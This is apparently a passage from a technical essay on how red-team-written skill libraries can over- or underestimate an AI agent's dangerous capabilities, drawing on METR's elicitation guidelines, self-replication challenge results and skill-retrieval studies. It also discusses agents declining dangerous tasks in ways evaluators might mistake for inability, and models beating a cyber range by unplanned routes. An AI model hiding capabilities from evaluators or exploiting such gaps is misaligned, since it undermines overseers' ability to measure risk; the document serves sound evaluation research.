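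## When does a seeded state overestimate what the agent could learn alone?

A seeded score is too high when it depends on help the agent could not have given itself within its learning budget. The red team may have written down answers, or knowledge the agent had no way of discovering. It may have learned from feedback the agent would never get, or chosen a plan the agent would have had to find for itself.

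### Four kinds of excess help

For example, a note given to the bicycle wholesaler's database agent might contain the correct stock count for a part that appears in the test. Filters like those of SkillsBench would catch that, but an intermediate result is harder to spot. If a test task is to find how many wheels the firm had at the end of 2013, a note that gives the number of wheels customers returned that year may leave the agent with only a subtraction to do.

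An expert may also know things that the agent could never learn from its own work, such as the reversed supplier codes that only the retired administrator remembers.

A seeded state can also draw on more feedback than the agent would get in use, which is harder to notice. The red team might compare 200 of the agent's stock counts with the correct figures and write a lesson from the errors. In use, the manager would correct only one task in 50, or 40 of the agent's 2,000 tasks. Suppose an error affects one task in 100, so the agent makes it 20 times. If the manager picks tasks to correct at random, the chance that the agent is never corrected on that error is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%.

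Finally, a library can save the agent from choosing a plan. An expert might try six ways of merging duplicate records and write up the one that works. The agent then learns how to carry out that method and that the other five aren't worth trying. Working alone, it might have spent its whole budget on a worse approach, even if it could have written every line of the note.

### METR's three kinds of failure

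Evaluators who help an agent during a test have to decide which of its failures to repair. METR's 2024 *autonomy evals guide* includes guidelines for this. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that represents what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without evaluators having to make all of those improvements first.

Evaluators start by training the model in basics such as following instructions and using tools, and give it the best supporting software they can. They then run it on development tasks, read the records and sort the remaining failures:

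| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do about it in the scored test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | The agent submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of its budget left | Fix the problem and rerun, correct the mistake by hand and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The agent reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it, after a good-faith effort to reduce such failures on the development tasks |
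| Trade-off: an easy fix exists here but might cause trouble on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or work on it during development and leave whatever remains |

The evaluators keep working on the development tasks until they have dealt with every spurious failure. They must also address all other major types of failure, but can stop after the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

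A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real. METR treats it as spurious if evaluators could prevent it by putting the same short text in every prompt. The text might give the date, explain how the tools work or describe what language models tend to do badly. The failure is real if the agent lacks a fact or hint that only a particular task requires. This distinction makes sense because anyone can add one general note before the test begins, but writing a hint for each task requires someone who already knows where the agent will go wrong.

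The guidelines also suggest that if a bad habit is spurious, an attentive person without expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct it, and it should consistently cause errors in the same direction. For example, a reminder could fix an agent's habit of assuming tasks are easier than they are, but an agent that misjudges difficulty in both directions probably has poor judgment.

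METR called these recommendations reasoned guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. It warned that the method would overestimate a model's capability if evaluators wrongly treated some failures as spurious.

METR later applied the categories to 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged 78 of the failures spurious, 68 real and six trade-offs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. A person rewound each run to that point, had the model propose several next actions, and continued with the first one that didn't contain the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

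METR took this as evidence that better software or training could overcome some of the failures. But evaluators should be careful about counting a spurious failure as a success. Doing so here would have credited the agent with ten successes, when only four runs succeeded after the repair. Three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action.

The experiment also shows how a human can help an agent without telling it anything, by rejecting bad actions that the agent hadn't rejected itself. Whether this help was excessive depends on whether software could have rejected them instead. METR found that an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, recognized the mistake in all 20 cases it was shown. Every case contained the mistake, though, so the test didn't measure how often GPT-4 Turbo would have rejected a good action.

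METR's elicitation guidelines are labeled version 0.1. METR hoped to update them, but no later version seems to have appeared. Its recent assessments of new models also rest on other kinds of evidence. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own.

### Which of four notes may stay?

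These guidelines concern what a model could do after some improvement. A seeded test of solitary learning has to ask what the agent could write down, so it needs a different rule for facts about a particular setting. (The "reasonable prompt" rule for password-locked models had the same limitation.) Suppose the red team has written four notes for the database agent:

| Note | METR's likely category if the agent fails without it | Could the agent learn it within its budget? | Decision |
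|---|---|---|---|
| "Before you submit, check how much time is left and use it to recheck your work." | Spurious | Probably, from runs that ended too early or too late | Keep |
| "To repair a report, run it on one day's data, then restore its steps one by one until the error returns." | Real | Probably, from error messages on many broken reports | Keep if the agent can develop something similar |
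| "The export tool drops every row after the 10,000th without warning." | Real | Yes, by exporting a table of known size and counting the rows | Keep |
| "The correct total for the March returns report is 4,318." | Real | Not before it meets that task | Remove |

The time reminder is the easiest case. It would help on almost any task, and if an agent fails because it lacks the reminder, we learn little about its ability to manage a database.

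The repair procedure is a less certain case. It covers a whole class of tasks and contains no answers, but an expert may have needed years to learn that it works better than reading the code from top to bottom. On its own, the agent could arrive at a clumsier version. The red team should therefore let the agent practice on broken reports, then compare how it scores using its own procedure and using the expert's.

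An evaluator following METR's guidelines wouldn't supply the export note in the scored test, because the fact is useless outside this one firm. The seeded library should still include it, because the agent works at that firm every day and has permission to run the experiment, so it could well discover the fact itself. If the agent weren't allowed to export tables, the evaluator would have to remove the note.

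Evaluators have to remove the March total because it replaces the work the task is supposed to measure. An agent that had already done the March report could legitimately remember the figure, as the bank's customer-service agents did on repeated tasks. If repeated tasks are common in the agent's real job, evaluators can include some, but they should score them separately and let the agent record the answers itself.

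### Measuring how much help an agent needs

The decision about each note is either yes or no, but help comes in degrees. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, measured it by giving a model more and more of the solution until it succeeded. They had a stronger model break math and scheduling problems into steps and work out the result of each. Then they rewrote each problem several times, first supplying the result of step one, then those of steps one and two, and so on, always leaving the last step for the model. The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the number of steps they had to supply:

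```
k = min { j : correct(j) = 1, and correct(i) = 0 for every i < j }
```

Here correct(j) is 1 if the model gets the right answer when given the results of the first j steps, and 0 otherwise. A model that solves the original problem has k = 0. If it fails even when given the results of every step but the last, An and colleagues set k to −1.

In their example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to add the eggs Janet uses (3 + 4 = 7), subtract them from the total (16 − 7 = 9), and multiply by the price (9 × 2 = $18). Suppose it fails on its own, still fails when told that Janet uses seven eggs, and succeeds when also told that nine are left. Then k is 2. The model can do the multiplication, but not the subtraction and multiplication together.

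An and colleagues tested six small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On one common type of scheduling problem, the problems a model could solve only with help typically required the results of two or three of the four available steps. Even with full scaffolding, a model failed on 5% to 25% of problems of this type.

A red team could adapt the measure by adding its notes one at a time, from general advice to specific results. If the agent succeeds after the general advice, the score is easier to defend than if it succeeds only after being told an intermediate figure. However, the measure depends on the order of the notes. In the egg problem, knowing that nine eggs remain might have been enough by itself, but the test always supplies the earlier step too.

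An and colleagues also ran a control that would work well for a seeded library. They took problems that three of the models had solved only with scaffolding and replaced the supplied results with placeholders, leaving the rest of the wording intact. Accuracy dropped from 100% to between 7.6% and 14.4%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the intermediate answers, which in a seeded library would be leakage, although An and colleagues present the result as showing that scaffolding differs from information leakage. A red team can run the same test on its own notes by replacing figures and file names with placeholders. If the score falls sharply, it depended mostly on those details, and the team needs to ask where they came from.

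Another measure counts the information an expert has to provide. It comes from dangerous-capability tests that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, report results for three of Google's models. The tests included ten challenges related to an agent spreading itself to other computers, such as installing a language model on a cloud server. None of the models passed any of the challenges from start to finish, so the researchers also counted intermediate milestones and the bits of expert intervention that each model would have needed to complete everything:

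| Model | Challenges passed | Milestones reached | Expert bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of eight takes three bits. These models needed more than 1,000 bits of help per challenge on average. The models are long out of date, but the measure is still useful because it showed differences between models that all scored zero. It also counts an expert's selections as help, while a search for leaked answers would miss them.

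Whether an agent could have found something out alone depends on the feedback it gets as well as the number of bits it needs. Suppose a report runs only with the right combination of four settings, each with ten options. A note giving the right one of the 10,000 combinations contains about 13 bits. An agent that learns only whether the report ran might need 10,000 attempts to find it. If the error message lists every wrong setting, the agent can change all of those settings on each attempt and needs at most ten attempts.

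### Does a short cue teach or unlock?

A few bits can also have a very large effect. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to carry out 100 skills without written instructions. The model learned the skills in five families, one after another. For each request, it had to produce a complete plan that named the right skills, filled in their details and linked them in the right order.

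Soon after training moved on to a new family of skills, the model seemed to have forgotten the previous one. At one point it failed all 408 test requests for 11 language and speech skills. When the researchers added the "skill address", the exact name of each skill the request called for, exact success rose from 0% to 69.85%.

The cue contained no steps or details of the request, so it seems to have unlocked something the model had already learned. The controls mostly support this:

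| What accompanied the request | Model that had learned the skills and seemed to forget them | Model that had never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct skill address | 69.85% | 0% |
| Wrong address from the same family | 6.86% | Not reported |
| A description of meaning, an unrelated address, random text or a general instruction | 0% | Not reported |
| Correct skill address and argument fields | Not reported | 70.10% |

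The untrained model recognized which skill the address meant for 92.65% of requests, but it could not write a correct plan. The address was therefore useful only to a model with the relevant training, and it became less useful even to that model as training continued on the next family. With one training method, success with the correct address fell from 77.45% to 58.82% within 20 steps.

Qiu and colleagues caution that the address also reveals part of the answer, since choosing the right skill is part of the task. In the last row of the table, the untrained model received the argument fields (the details each skill requires) along with the address, and it did as well as the trained model did with the address alone. Much of what training added may therefore have been knowledge of those fields. A slightly longer note could supply that knowledge, so two models could get nearly the same score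 even if the note unlocked an ability one already had and taught the other something new.

With either kind of help, whether we overestimate what an agent could learn alone depends on whether it could have come up with the cue. Qiu and colleagues' model never saw a list of skill names, but many harnesses show an agent the names in its library. An agent that learns whether each attempt succeeded could try them in turn, which wouldn't take long with 11 names. The cue would be much harder to find if the agent got no feedback, or if each request needed several skills combined.

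### Could the agent have written this library?

These judgments are easier to check when the red team records how the agent could have learned each fact. The record for the export note might read, "We found this in practice task 31, when we exported a table of 12,400 rows and got 10,000. The agent has the same permission and can count the rows itself." A note whose record says "known from an earlier job" needs further testing. The team should write these records as it works, because once it has seen the scores it will have a reason to remember some sources more favorably.

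Keeping the authors away from the test items prevents them from copying answers, but they can still use knowledge that the agent could never acquire, for example by writing a note about the reversed codes. Making notes traceable addresses this problem, but a traceable note can still contain a test answer, so the two safeguards complement each other.

To find out which notes matter, evaluators can remove one at a time and rerun the test:

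```
effect of a note = score with the full library
                   − score with that note removed
```

If removing a doubtful note lowers the score only from 50% to 49%, it matters little whether the agent could have learned it alone. But removing notes one at a time can miss the effect of notes that overlap. If two notes both explain the reversed codes, removing either one may not change the score, even though removing both lowers it by ten points. Evaluators should therefore also remove all the doubtful notes together. This takes less work than testing 40 notes separately, and it shows how much of the score depends on them.

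The most direct way to check an important note is to have the agent try to rediscover it. Evaluators can give fresh copies of the agent the relevant practice tasks, with only the feedback and access that the budget allows, and see what notes they write. Someone other than the expert should compare their notes with the original. A copy might record that "exports are sometimes incomplete", which is correct but much less useful than the exact limit. Rerunning the test with the agent's note in place of the expert's would show how much the difference matters.

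If one copy of the agent finds the fact in a note, that is enough to show the agent could learn it alone, since an argument that the agent is incapable has to hold for its best copy. Failure is weaker evidence, because if each copy had a 25% chance of finding the fact, ten copies would all miss it about 6% of the time, and a developer might later run thousands of copies.

Even if each note passes this check, the agent may be unable to learn the whole library alone. Suppose the library covers ten errors like the one that a third of the copies would hear about from the manager. If the corrections are independent, only about one copy in 60,000 would hear about all ten. The agent also has to fit all of its experiments into one budget. Evaluators can test groups of notes together, or require that the rediscovery times for all the notes add up to no more than the 2,000 tasks. A simple sum would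 be too strict, though, because one task can teach several lessons.

### The cost of false alarms

One reply is that a safety test should err on the high side, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than investigating a harmless one. METR (2024) takes a similar view in an example protocol for testing whether models can act autonomously. It suggests setting very conservative thresholds at first, because the tests are uncertain and a developer can pause to gather more information. If a model crosses a threshold, METR says the developer should often delay its plans and build better tests rather than take expensive action against a risk that may not exist.

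This is a good reason to keep some doubtful notes, but it can't justify unlimited help. If a library contained all the answers, any agent able to read and copy them would score high. The test would then flag harmless agents as readily as dangerous ones, so its results would be uninformative. Even with much less help, frequent false alarms would delay useful systems and lead developers to disregard the results.

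Replacing a test after it raises an alarm is also risky. METR notes that developers might face intense pressure to design new evaluations that produce the result they want, which would undermine the purpose of publicly committing to a threshold. A red team that is allowed to remove notes after seeing a high score could likewise keep removing them until it gets the score it wants.

A developer can avoid much of this by deciding in advance how to handle doubtful notes. It could first test the agent with the full library against the invented 40% danger threshold used earlier. If the agent scores 30%, any excess help doesn't affect the conclusion, because removing it probably wouldn't raise the score. The developer would still have to consider what the library lacks. If the agent scores 60%, evaluators rerun the test without the notes that fail the agreed checks and publish both scores. If the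 second score is 34%, they have reason to doubt that the agent could become dangerous by itself, and to test that with a longer learning run. The 60% would still matter if someone with the red team's expertise could give the agent the same notes.

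## When does a seeded state underestimate what the agent could learn alone?

A seeded score is too low when the agent could have built a library that serves it better than the red team's. This can happen even if every procedure the experts wrote is correct. The agent may never open the right skill, or it may have so much text in its context that it performs worse. It may also follow an expert's method when its own is better, or receive notes that suit a different model.

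The underestimate is easy to spot when the seeded score is clearly below the cold-start score. The agent can always keep its library empty by writing nothing, so the red team's library can't be the best one available to it. More often, the seeded agent beats the cold-start agent but falls short of what it could have reached alone, and comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the shortfall.

### Skills the agent never opens

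Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested how much of the benefit of skills remains when an agent has to find them for itself. They collected 34,198 skills from public repositories, then ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks under six conditions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, got these results:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
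|---|---|
| The skills written for the task, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with the agent free to ignore them | 51.2% |
| The same skills among distractors, for a total of five | 43.5% |
| Five skills it found by searching the whole collection, which included those written for the task | 40.1% |
| Five skills it found after the researchers removed those written for the task | 38.4% |
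| No skills | 35.4% |

When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded every skill written for the task in 49% of runs. This fell to 31% once the researchers added distractors. All of those skills were still available, and the agent had only five to choose from, but they now raised its score by about eight points, compared with 20 under forced loading.

The distractors were hard to ignore because the researchers had found them by searching for skills relevant to the task. A red team's library may cause similar confusion, since ten skills about one database are more alike than ten skills on unrelated subjects.

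Forcing Qwen3.5 to load the skills raised its score from 31.6% to 41.2%. Forced loading made almost no difference to the score of Kimi K2.5, which opened at least one skill in 86% of runs without being told to, compared with 62% for Claude. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent may load a skill and still fail to use it well. Each model ran in its own harness, so the harness may explain part of the differences between models.

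### From a few helpful skills to 202

A larger library can make useful skills much harder to find. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, took tasks from SkillsBench and kept only those for which every supplied skill raised a model's success rate by at least four points. This left 38 task-model pairs, 21 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran the agents with the helpful skills alone and then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills, the largest of which contained the skills for every task in the benchmark.

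| Library | Runs that opened only helpful skills | Runs that opened some other skill | Runs that opened no skill | Fall in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | 88.0% | 0% | 12.0% | |
| 52 skills | 80.3% | 3.7% | 16.1% | 8 |
| 102 skills | 64.4% | 7.3% | 28.3% | 14 |
| 202 skills | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% | 21 |

Song and Wei wanted to know whether agents were choosing badly or whether the longer list of descriptions was making them work worse. They therefore wrote the success rate as a sum, multiplying the share of runs of each type by the success rate of those runs. With rounded figures, the sums look like this:

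```
                  only helpful      none opened      some other
                  skills opened                      skill opened

helpful only:     0.880 × 0.52  +  0.120 × 0.12                   ≈ 0.47
202 skills:       0.526 × 0.45  +  0.385 × 0.07  +  0.089 × 0.09  ≈ 0.27
```

Most of the fall occurred because far fewer runs opened only the helpful skills. Song and Wei attribute 14 of the 21 points to this (95% confidence interval 6 to 26) and call it skill shadowing, since one skill can hide another. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, for instance, the agent picked a skill for extracting video frames, whose description seemed to fit better than those of the skills that worked. The other seven points come from lower success among runs of the same type. The longer list may have lowered success in these runs, but the confidence interval for the seven points is −13 to 25,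 so it may have had no such effect.

The two models also failed in different ways. With 202 skills, Haiku opened none in 65.9% of its runs. Sonnet nearly always opened something, but in 14% of runs it opened a skill that wasn't among the helpful ones.

The 21-point fall is not typical of large libraries. Zhang points out that it was measured on tasks where every skill was known to help, and that the researchers don't say whether they chose those tasks using the same runs they later scored. If they did, lucky runs would have inflated the starting score and exaggerated the fall.

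Models also differ widely in how large a library they can handle. In *SkillBrowser* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the skill it needed 71.2% of the time when it saw four skill descriptions and 7.1% when it saw 512. In *SkillCoach* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 selected at least one correct skill in 60% of cases when 50,000 others were available, and GPT-5.5 did so in 40%. A red team has to measure how library size affects the agent it is testing.

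### Why SkillsBench found few discovery problems

Li and colleagues found in SkillsBench that agents usually discovered the relevant skills, which seems to contradict these results. Much of the difference comes from what the agents had to choose from. SkillsBench supplies only the skills written for each task, usually about two and always between one and seven. When Song and Wei's agents likewise had only the skills written for their task, they opened them in 88% of runs.

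The studies also defined discovery differently. Liu and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which an agent had to load every relevant skill, so one that opened only one of two fell short even though it had found something useful. The skills Claude skipped may not have mattered much, because forcing it to load every skill added only 4.2 points when there were no distractors.

This doesn't explain why Claude opened at least one skill in only 62% of Liu and colleagues' runs. Part of the reason may be that Song and Wei kept only tasks on which the skills had already helped, and a skill rarely helps an agent that doesn't open it. SkillsBench also tested newer models. The studies suggest that discovery is a minor problem in a small, tailored library but can become the main one when the agent must choose among many similar skills.

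Libraries that agents build themselves can also become crowded. *Library Drift*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, describes agents that keep adding skills without removing those that fail, until retrieval gets worse and performance stops improving. A crowded seeded library therefore leads to an underestimate only if the agent could have kept its own library less crowded. It might well manage this, because it can learn from its own failures which skill descriptions it tends to overlook.

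### Too much text and the wrong method

Making the agent read every skill to get around the discovery problem can hurt its performance. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks involving live economic data. They succeeded on 28.1% of tasks with no skills and 28.3% with five skills retrieved for the task, but only 11.4% with all 50 skills. *SkillAlign* (2026) found a similar problem in a simulated household with 1,000 skills available. The agent scored 47.9 when it saw the skills in full and 72.1 when it saw compressed versions.

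Even an agent that opens the right skill may do worse by following it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills can fail when agents follow them too rigidly or when a task needs a different approach. Some of the expert-written skills in SkillsBench had this effect. *SkillsInjector* (2026) also found skills that matched a task's topic but lowered the success rate, so a red team can't rule out the problem by checking that each skill is relevant.

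An expert may write a skill that lowers an agent's score because a method that suits people doesn't always suit an agent. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler's expert recommends finding duplicate records by comparing part names, because nobody has time to compare 20 years of orders for every pair. The agent does have time, and on its own it might have discovered that comparing order histories finds duplicates that comparing names misses. If it follows the expert's skill instead, it will score lower.

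A skill might interfere even if the agent never opens it. *The Regression Tax* (2026) found tasks that an agent completed without a skill library but failed with one, even though it had read none of the skills' instructions. The skills' names and descriptions may have changed how it worked. But Zhang notes that the researchers ran each task only once per condition, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

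### Skills that suit another model

Skills may also be written at the wrong level for the agent that uses them. The clearest evidence comes from *SkillOS*, in which Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the curator, to maintain a skill library for another, the executor. After each task the executor attempted, the curator read the record and could add, revise or delete skills. The executor itself never changed.

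The researchers trained the curator, a copy of Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on groups of related tasks. If a skill it wrote after one task helped the executor with later tasks in the group, the curator earned a reward. Making valid edits carried equal weight, while useful content and brevity earned much smaller rewards. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the success rates were:

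| Who maintained the library | Qwen3-8B as executor | Qwen3-32B as executor | Gemini 2.5 Pro as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no library) | 47.9% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a curator | 53.1% | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained as a curator | 50.7% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a curator | 61.2% | 68.6% | 80.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, wrote less useful skills for Qwen3-8B than Qwen3-8B wrote for itself, even before training. When Gemini was the executor, its own skills worked almost as well as the trained curator's, and the difference was within the variation between runs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's skills may not match a weaker executor's abilities or habits. A human expert could make the same mistake by writing as if for a colleague who would fill in the gaps.

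These results show that a trained curator can beat one that merely follows instructions. Whether it can beat an expert is untested, because the comparison included other memory systems but no human-written library. Training took about three days on 16 high-end processors and changed the curator's weights. An agent that only takes notes can't do that, so the untrained curators are a better guide to what it could achieve. But a developer could later attach a trained curator to a deployed agent without changing the agent's weights, and a seeded test designed around note-taking alone might miss the gain from doing so.

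A red team could still learn from how the curator changed during training. At first, it mostly added new skills, often padded with general tips. Later, it put more effort into revising existing skills and added instructions for what to do when a step fails.

### Could a history of ordinary work cause refusals?

A seeded state might also lower a dangerous-capability score by making the agent more cautious. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open-weight models 400 harmful requests, such as committing fraud or gaining unauthorized access. Each request came either at the start of a conversation or after the agent had completed up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking account balances or listing files.

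After 20 ordinary tasks, all seven models handled more harmful requests safely, with gains of 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.7% to 57.8%, reaching 38.8% after the first task. The largest Gemma model, which was already fairly safe, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks, the average gain was 23 points.

Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the history to find out which mattered. The users' ordinary requests had more effect than the agent's replies, and safety rose even with random text in place of those replies. The researchers suggest that a run of ordinary requests puts the model more firmly in the role of an agent, which makes it more careful. A history of real work did not harm the agents' performance on ordinary tool-use tests.

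We can only infer that a seeded state would have the same effect, because the history in this study was part of the current conversation, whereas a seeded state consists of saved skills and notes. A library of procedures may not resemble a conversation closely enough to matter. Full records of earlier tasks resemble one much more, and one reason to include them is that they helped agents in SkillEvolBench more than most skills did. The models in this study were also fairly small, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. *Remembering More, Risking More* found that some kinds of accumulated memory made agents less safe, so the effect could go in either direction.

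If the inference is right, the seeded agent would do well on ordinary tasks and badly on dangerous ones, and evaluators could easily conclude that it lacked the dangerous skill when it was declining to use it. Evaluators can check by running the dangerous tasks with the same skills but without the records of past work, in addition to taking the usual precautions against refusals. This check is needed even if a deployed agent would have a cautious history too, because a user with bad intentions could keep its skills and start a new conversation.

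### What the authors lack

Even a red team that avoids all these problems has less time than the agent. Suppose two experts work on the wholesaler's library for 20 days and each reads the records of ten tasks a day. Together they will review 400 tasks, while the agent's learning budget is 2,000. If the developer deploys hundreds of copies that share their notes, the gap becomes much larger.

Agents can also write more skills than most red teams could write and test. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent that began with five basic skills had 41 after practicing on one benchmark and 235 after practicing on another that covered eight academic fields. The count doesn't measure the skills' quality, though, and a library of 235 might suffer from shadowing.

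Experts' advantage is what they already know, so their lack of time matters most for facts that only come up on the job, such as an export tool that fails at a certain size. They can partly compensate by choosing which records to read, for instance by starting with the failures.

More time won't help if the best method is one that no expert knows. An expert's procedure can then hold the agent back, as weak demonstrators did with the password-locked models. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the AI Security Institute's hardest range by routes its designers hadn't planned. A library based on the planned routes might have steered the models away from the ones they found. The risk of an underestimate is therefore greatest where agents are catching up with the experts who write their skills.

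### Remedies and what they cost

Forced loading means the agent doesn't have to find the relevant skills itself. In Liu and colleagues' study, it added 4.2 points for Claude and 9.6 for Qwen, and evaluators only need to add an instruction. But someone has to choose which skills to load, since loading all of them could crowd the agent's context, as in *EconSkills*. If that person has read the test task, their choice may give away part of the solution. A rule fixed in advance, such as loading the repair skills for every repair task, avoids most of this problem.

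Evaluators should also run the agent without forced loading to see how much discovery matters. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) has a suitable design. It tests an agent with no skills, with skills that a person selected, and with a full library from which the agent chooses. If the agent scores 50% with selected skills and 38% with the full library, 12 points depend on finding the right skill. The red team should treat the 50% as the better estimate, because an agent with months of experience could learn to write skill descriptions that it notices.

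Several small libraries can replace one large one. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of how skill libraries change over time, concludes that a library for a narrow range of tasks can beat a comprehensive one that contains it. In *SkillAxe* (2026), an agent working on spreadsheets scored 52.0% both with 69 skills that a model had written without revision and with 22 skills that the researchers' system had revised after testing.

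If evaluators split the library, they have to assign each task to a part of it, and a wrong assignment can lower the agent's success rate. On tasks for which *EconSkills* had no matching skill, an agent succeeded 11.4% of the time when it received the closest skill as an optional hint, compared with 16.7% without the hint. Some tasks should therefore get no skill. The red team should use development tasks to decide these assignments before the scored test.

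Letting the agent revise the experts' drafts can correct a poor match between author and model. Liu and colleagues tested this on skills that agents had found by searching. For each task, the agent read the skills, attempted a solution, judged its own work without seeing the grader, and wrote a new set of skills before its real attempt. Claude's success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%, and the share of runs in which it opened a skill rose from 44% to 72%. But Kimi's success rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, possibly because it misjudged which skills were useful.

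This kind of revision requires an extra attempt at every task and depends on good starting material. When the researchers removed the skills written for the tasks, revision barely changed Claude's score, which went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Revising each skill in advance, without seeing the task, took less work per task but raised Claude's score only from 40.1% to 42.0%. The red team should keep its own drafts and use the revised versions only if they do better on development tasks.

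The red team can also add the best material that the agent wrote for itself. This is probably the most reliable way to avoid missing a method that the experts don't know, but it takes a lot of extra work unless evaluators have already built self-accumulated libraries for comparison. Evaluators also can't use the combined library to test independently whether experts can outdo the agent, so they should keep a version without the agent's material and score both.

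Finally, a second red team can try to beat the first. It should start without seeing the first team's library, but know the score it has to beat on the development tasks. Evaluators then test both frozen libraries on the same unseen tasks. If the second team wins by eight points, and its library contains only what the agent could have learned, the first estimate was probably about eight points too low.

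A second team roughly doubles the cost of expert time. If it fails to win, the two teams may share blind spots, so they should differ as much as possible. One could be made up of database experts, and the other of people who study how agents fail, working with several AI models that propose and test their own skills.

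## Can the result serve as an upper bound?

A seeded score is an upper bound on what an agent could learn alone only if no library the agent could write itself would score higher. Evaluators can test this assumption on harmless tasks, but they can't prove it for dangerous ones. In a study from October 2026, skills that an agent had written and tested beat human-written skills on average.

### What the score is supposed to bound

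Hold the model, the harness and the set of tasks fixed, so that only the agent's state s can vary, meaning its skill library and memory. Write C(s) for the agent's expected success from that state:

```
C(s) = average, over all tasks x, of the probability that
       the agent solves x when it starts in state s
```

Let T be the learning budget, which covers the tasks, feedback and access the agent gets. Let R(T) be the set of states it could reach within that budget. The quantity to estimate is then:

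```
C*(T) = sup { C(s) : s in R(T) }
```

The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that no reachable state's score exceeds. If the wholesaler's database agent could end up with any of three libraries, scoring 25%, 38% and 45%, the supremum is 45%, even if the agent would rarely write the third.

Taken literally, this definition is too demanding. A language model samples its words partly at random, so it has a tiny chance of writing almost any note, including one that contains next month's correct stock counts by luck. R(T) then contains nearly every possible text, and the budget hardly limits it.

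A high quantile is a more practical target. If a developer ran the whole learning period many times with fresh copies of the agent and scored each copy's final library, the 99% quantile would be the score that 99% of copies did not exceed. Somebody has to choose the percentage, though, and the right choice depends on how many copies the developer will run. If 1,000 copies learn independently, about ten of them will exceed the 99% quantile. To have a 95% chance that none exceeds the limit, the developer needs the 99.995% quantile. Copies that share their notes are more like a single agent with a much larger budget.

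The supremum can't fall as the budget grows, because the agent could always stop writing. But libraries sometimes get worse as they grow, so a quantile can fall, and evaluators who use one should measure it at several points in the learning period.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity for programs that search for better prompts. It is the average performance, on new tasks, of the prompt that a search with budget B returns. This definition also makes the budget part of what evaluators measure. But an average could hide the one unusually good copy that would make an inability argument false.

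### From a lower bound to an upper estimate

Let e be the state that the red team writes. The score C(e) shows that the model can do at least this well with some text. Since somebody might write a better text, C(e) is strictly a lower bound on what the model can do with text in general. It becomes an upper estimate of what the agent could learn alone only with the dominance assumption:

```
C(e) ≥ C(s) for every s in R(T),   and therefore   C(e) ≥ C*(T)
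```

Suppose a red team tries to be fair by keeping only notes that the agent could have learned, all together, within its budget. Then e is itself a reachable state, so C(e) can't be higher than C*(T), and the two are equal only if the team has found the best reachable library. A perfectly fair library therefore gives a lower bound on C*(T). A safe upper estimate usually has to include some help that the agent couldn't have acquired within its budget.

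Evaluators can use both kinds of library to bound the agent's best reachable score. In the earlier example, the agent scored 60% with the full library and 34% without the doubtful notes. Leaving sampling error aside, the best reachable score is at least 34% if the agent could have written the remaining notes itself, and at most 60% if no library it could write would beat the full one. The lower bound is easier to defend because evaluators can check whether copies of the agent rediscover the notes, while the upper bound has to hold for every library that any copy might write.

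### A better-written library that scores lower

Dominance depends on how the agent performs with a library, which isn't the same as how well someone wrote it. Suppose the database agent solves 20% of its tasks when it opens no skill. With the expert's skill open, it solves 90%, but the description is easy to overlook and the agent opens the skill on only half of its tasks. With its own, cruder skill open, it solves 75%, and it opens that skill on 90% of tasks. If the tasks on which it opens a skill are no easier or harder than the others, the scores are:

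```
expert's library:      0.50 × 90%  +  0.50 × 20%  =  55%
agent's own library:   0.90 × 75%  +  0.10 × 20%  =  69.5%
```

A database specialist who compared the two procedures would rightly prefer the expert's. But if the danger threshold were 60%, the seeded test would place the agent below it, even though a reachable library takes the agent well above it. Forced loading would put the expert's library ahead again, by 90% to 75%, but it wouldn't help if the agent had found a better method than the expert.

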